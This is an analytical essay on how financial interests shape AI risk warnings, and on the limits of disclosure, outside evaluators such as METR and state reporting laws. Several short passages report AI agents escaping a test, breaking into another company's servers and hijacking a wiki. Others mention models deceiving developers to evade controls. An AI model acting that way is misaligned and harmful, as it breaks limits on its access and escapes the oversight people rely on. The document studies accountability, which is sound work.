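For similar reasons, the existential warning is weak evidence that Anthropic believes what it says in public. A company that had talked about extinction for years but privately thought it was nonsense would probably include the warning to protect itself. Leaving it out would have been much more revealing. The filing's most useful detail is its acknowledgment of concern about existential risk even "within our organization". This describes what people at Anthropic already think, so it supports Coxon's claim, though the filing doesn't say how many share the concern.

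The filing also lists Anthropic's position on safety as a financial risk that could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Another passage says that a serious accident with anyone's frontier AI could damage the whole industry and harm Anthropic's business. These passages are some evidence against the view that the company plans to profit from alarm and strict regulation, though they don't prove that warnings lose it money overall.

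### Money in the 2026 elections

People with money in AI have backed both sides of the argument about regulation. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI campaign groups, opposes candidates who want stricter rules for AI or limits on data centres. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife promised it $50 million in total, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). Another network, Public First, supports candidates who favour regulation. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to its nonprofit arm. Google and Meta have also launched a campaign group in California, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*.

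Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million on the primary elections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis of election records by *The Intercept*. About 42% of that, $21.3 million, went on a single New York contest, in which Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, ran for Congress and lost in June. Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million and had $34 million in cash left.

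This spending is evidence against the view that the whole industry profits from alarm and regulation. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz have a great deal of money in AI, and they paid to defeat people who wanted to regulate it. Anthropic's $20 million is harder to interpret, because a company could have given it either to protect itself from competitors or out of sincere worry.

Voters couldn't easily see who was paying. Federal law requires an advertisement to name the group that bought it but not the group's donors, and the groups' names reveal little. Think Big, part of Leading the Future's network, attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. A viewer would have learned nothing about AI regulation from this. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which makes the money harder to trace.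 A watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to *The Intercept*'s request for comment.

Carson's article in Fortune praised Amodei's call for a slowdown and urged Congress to act. The byline identified Carson as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, but didn't mention that he also helps lead Public First, which had taken money from Anthropic. Fortune may have written the byline, and Anthropic's gift was public, but few readers would have made the connection.

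OpenAI's staff objected to donations by the company's president, Greg Brockman. Lovely (2026) used internal Slack messages to report on the dispute for *Semafor* in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. On 1 June, Jason Kwon, the strategy chief, gave employees a preview of a blog post about the company's position on AI policy and politics. By the end of September, Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that he called the matter "so much of a distraction".

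Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI employees' own political donations lined up with those of Anthropic, a direct competitor. Many of these employees own OpenAI shares, as Brockman does, so owning shares doesn't determine where someone stands on regulation.

### Testing the two explanations

Once people have nothing left to sell, they should warn less about catastrophe if their warnings were marketing, and more if money had been suppressing them. Three kinds of evidence can therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

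| Evidence | If warnings are marketing | If money suppresses warnings |
|---|---|---|
| People with no stake | Calmer than insiders | More alarmed than insiders |
| People who have left | Calmer than before | More outspoken than before |
| Private messages | Calmer than public statements | Gloomier than public statements |

People outside the companies disagree about the risk of extinction. The computer scientist and writer Newport rejects the warnings. He argues that an AI agent is an ordinary program that keeps asking a language model what to do next, and that developers who use such agents every day don't fear that they will go rogue. His argument became weaker in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers. By contrast, in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of extinction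 or a similarly permanent loss of human control was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

Amodei's estimate of 10–25% is higher than that, as would be expected if the warnings were marketing. But the gap could also come from who chooses to work at Anthropic, or from what its staff see before outsiders do. Many of the researchers in the survey also had company ties.

The marketing explanation doesn't account well for the warnings of people who left. Coxon said he was leaving the AI industry, and he became more outspoken as he gave up his shares. Kokotajlo kept warning about AI after refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Some other well-known departures are weaker evidence because the people gained new stakes in AI, as when Sutskever started a rival company and Leike joined Anthropic. People who leave because they are worried are also far more likely to announce it than those who leave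 for a better job, so nobody knows what the typical former employee thinks. Still, these cases make it very unlikely that the warnings are only a sales pitch. Anthropic's leaders could believe the warnings and also have noticed that they help the company's reputation.

Few private messages about extinction have become public. In May 2015, Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit. Altman had written on his blog that February that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, so his private and public statements matched before he had OpenAI to promote. But Musk was already known for fearing AI, and he became one of OpenAI's main donors, so the email may have been partly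 a pitch.

The Slack messages from OpenAI are about politics, so they are little evidence of how dangerous its staff think AI is. The most direct evidence of private opinion at Anthropic is still Coxon's account of what his colleagues believed, which Hubinger confirmed in public.

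## Disclosure, outside evaluators and reporting laws

The public learned how frightened some of Anthropic's staff are because Coxon quit and posted about it. Other remedies don't require a resignation: speakers can declare what they stand to gain, outsiders can inspect a company's work, and governments can make companies publish facts they would rather withhold. None of these addresses all five ways money influences the public record. Declaring interests is the easiest, but experiments suggest it can backfire.

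### Funding statements

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has required funding statements since 2020. Researchers whose paper is accepted must declare any outside support for the work, such as grants or donated equipment, and any related financial interests from the three years before submission, such as consulting fees. The statement goes just before the references. NeurIPS hides authors' names from reviewers, so authors leave the statement out of the draft they submit. The people who decide whether to accept a paper therefore can't take its funding into account.

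These statements help with the first route, the choice of whom to fund, because readers can see which companies pay for published research. But each statement covers only one paper, so somebody has to go through thousands of papers to find out whether a sponsor has skewed a whole field. A paper that a company held back has no statement. A statement also doesn't release anyone from a non-disparagement agreement or make a grantee less afraid of a funder. It leaves out money that hasn't arrived yet, such as the gifts that the fictional Nadia hopes to get from Anthropic's founders.

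Declaring a financial interest doesn't stop a researcher from checking a convenient result less carefully, but it might help readers allow for that. Whether it does depends on how researchers and readers react to the declaration.

### The coin-jar experiment

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the effects of disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to play a game about jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could examine the jar up close, and each sent an estimator a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this incentive.

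| What earned the adviser more | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4. The estimators became more suspicious, guessing $6.02 below the advice instead of $3.35. But the extra $2.67 they subtracted didn't offset the $4 increase, so they guessed higher than estimators who had no warning.

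Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons for the worse advice. An adviser who expects people to discount what she says can exaggerate to compensate, and she may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. An executive who opens a talk by mentioning his shares could react the same way.

But the advisers were students dealing with strangers and had no reputation to lose. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in 2009 that disclosure reduced bias when listeners could punish advisers. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to turn it down, which let them say they had none.

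AI researchers publish under their own names for years, so the later experiments probably apply to them better than the coin-jar experiments do. If so, funding statements may help more by leading some researchers to refuse the money than by warning readers. This won't help much inside AI companies, where equity comes with the job.

Readers can also use a disclosure to dismiss sound work. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying each trial's funder and quality. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had paid for the trial as when the US government had. They rated company trials lower whether or not the trials were well run. By contrast, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) told some reviewers at a medical journal about authors' conflicts of interest, and those reviewers rated the papers much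 as the others did.

A disclosure may make readers discount a paper heavily or not at all, and either reaction may not match the size of the bias. The funding effect in medicine is too modest to justify ignoring a rigorous trial, and readers of AI research have even less information to judge by. A disclosure is most useful when readers can also check the work, for example by examining the paper's code and data, because then they don't have to guess how far to trust the authors.

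### Payment, access and friendship

An outside evaluator tests a company's models or safety practices but isn't part of the company. It may still depend on the company for income or access, and ending one dependence doesn't end the other.

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment that changed this for about half of 473 factories. Their auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made several changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much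 of the improvement came from the new way of paying.

METR refuses money from AI companies, so it largely doesn't depend on them for funding. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. But it accepts significant free use of the companies' models. It needs to use the models to test them, but it also uses this free access for its own research and engineering, and would lose that benefit if a company withdrew it.

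Access is harder to replace than funding. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that METR sees unreleased models only because companies choose to show them. If one donor leaves, METR can look for another, but only OpenAI can grant access to OpenAI's unreleased models. METR could therefore lose access by publishing a harsh report, and donations could not restore it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because of personal ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit. That is the right standard for a formal audit, but METR has said it never meant to claim to audit anyone (*Clarifying METR's auditing role*). A strict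 rule would also exclude many of the people who understand these models best. Ties to an AI company also don't always make someone sympathetic to it. For example, Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR, left OpenAI's economics team with a complaint about its "advocacy arm".

### How METR's terms changed

In August 2025, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. In a "note on independence", METR explained that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions on LessWrong: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background about an interim report. He said the redactions hadn't affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a post METR hadn't intended as formal oversight.

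The note let readers decide how much OpenAI's approval mattered. But if OpenAI had refused approval, the public would have seen neither the findings nor the note.

Companies still had a lot of control over what outside evaluators published in 2026. Companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could redact non-public information or withdraw at any point. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

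On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. It also set a standard for independence that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides which passages fall into them.

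Three weeks later METR published its study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which it had begun in August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free model use for the work. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was allowed to share its main conclusions, reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them.

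Anthropic redacted nothing from a review it could have vetoed, but it redacted most of the key evidence from a study based on much deeper access. This is probably because the reviewers had read only a risk report that Anthropic had written, while the study's researchers saw internal data and interviewed staff. An evaluator who sees more secrets can report more that a company may want to remove, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of independence.

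Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim serves both safety and profit, as do OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-4's design. Outsiders can't tell which mattered more, but METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so they can see where the gaps are.

METR could also check one of Anthropic's public statements, only because it had access to a private report. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true one exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested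 that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but it was more reassuring than an estimate so close to two justified.

### OpenAI's terms

Sam Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and Goodfire, which studies their inner workings. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

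| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator can see | What the company can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | About what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Material in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them |
| OpenAI and METR | Models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Confidential information |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by staff |
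| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models | Confidential information |

OpenAI can also ask the evaluators to delay publication. It approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and desks. Six weeks is a short time to examine a company's tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months.

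Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), usefully bars OpenAI from requesting redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, though it can request them for confidential information. However, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but it can also keep true facts out of Apollo's reports if nobody wrote them down. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers switched off a safety check for a week. If Apollo can't find this in the records and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how this limits its conclusions.

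The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a bigger gap, because a company's strongest models may be ones it hasn't released. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is meant to be independent, but it answers to the foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and so benefits financially when the company does well.

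Goodfire is the least like a watchdog. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it plans to publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. A firm that might sell itself to a customer has a reason to please that customer, though Goodfire apparently wanted to stay separate.

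Anthropic gives its evaluators more access than OpenAI does, but both companies decide what counts as confidential, and either could end its arrangement. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners, and Gyges is right that METR lacks their authority. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

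### What evaluators can and can't fix

Outside evaluators help most to counter motivated reasoning, because they have less reason than staff to want a model to pass. They also make it harder for a company to publish only its good results, as long as they can report what it withheld. But money can affect evaluators in the same ways it affects companies. Evaluators sign confidentiality agreements of their own and may soften a finding to keep their access, and donors decide which evaluators exist.

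Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, raises a more basic problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make precise claims about safety and nobody has a settled way to test whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. If experts would read the same evidence differently, an evaluator's verdict is partly opinion, and the public needs the evidence to judge it. This is a strong objection to the redactions in METR's November study, but a weaker objection to giving evaluators access, since without access there would have been no evidence or verdict.

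Companies reply that their secrets are more likely to leak if more people see them. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached either time, but the attacks show that evaluators are targets. That is a good reason to give six vetted people access on company equipment rather than send files to many outside groups, but not to keep evaluators out, since thousands of employees can already see some of those secrets.

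### What companies disclose without evaluators

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies publish about their main models. It gives one point for each of 100 kinds of information, on subjects such as training data, computing power, risks and use. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025.

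The drop exaggerates how much individual companies changed. Of the 14 developers in the 2024 edition, nine also appear in the next one. The five that don't had averaged 63, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 22.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
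| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |

The average score of these nine companies fell from 55 to 49, but the researchers had also changed many of the questions and made some stricter, so even this comparison isn't exact. Still, stricter questions alone probably don't explain how far Meta's and Mistral's scores fell. IBM's score of 95 suggests that secrecy on this scale isn't commercially necessary, though IBM doesn't compete to build the most powerful models and may have less to hide. The index also gives companies credit for publishing unflattering facts, so a high score doesn't mean that a company's models are safe.

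### Reporting laws in three states

The December 2025 scores came just before California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

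SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The developer must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

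New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers above the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies usually do in accounting, the audits could go wrong as they did at the factories in Gujarat.

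These laws address selective publication by limiting companies' freedom to withhold certain bad news. The whistleblower rules in SB 53 also limit the use of contracts to silence staff. But the laws don't regulate the choice of which research to fund, and a manager can sincerely convince himself that an incident wasn't critical. The laws also don't stop academics from avoiding a subject for fear of losing a company's support.

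A reporting law can also leave out the incidents people most want to know about. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. Nolan writes that the company reportedly knew for months and said nothing until independent researchers revealed it. Under SB 53, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A hijacked wiki probably wouldn't qualify unless OpenAI decided that it met that test. A lower threshold would bring in more early warnings but also many trivial reports, and an office that receives hundreds of those may overlook a serious incident.

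The cost of complying is a weak objection to laws that apply only to big developers, but the fines are also small for companies of that size. Anthropic has revenue of about $48 billion a year, so a $1 million fine would equal about 11 minutes of revenue, and the company would have more reason to fear the publicity.

Box-ticking is a more serious worry, because under SB 53 each company writes the framework it must obey. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises, since a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is hard to break, while a company that promises to stop training at a specific danger sign risks a fine. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Critics and customers can at least compare the new version with the original.

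Investigators can ask for more than these laws require companies to publish. In early October 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. Depending on what he asked for, the company may have to hand over internal messages and test results that no framework would mention. The public may not see them unless the case reaches a court.
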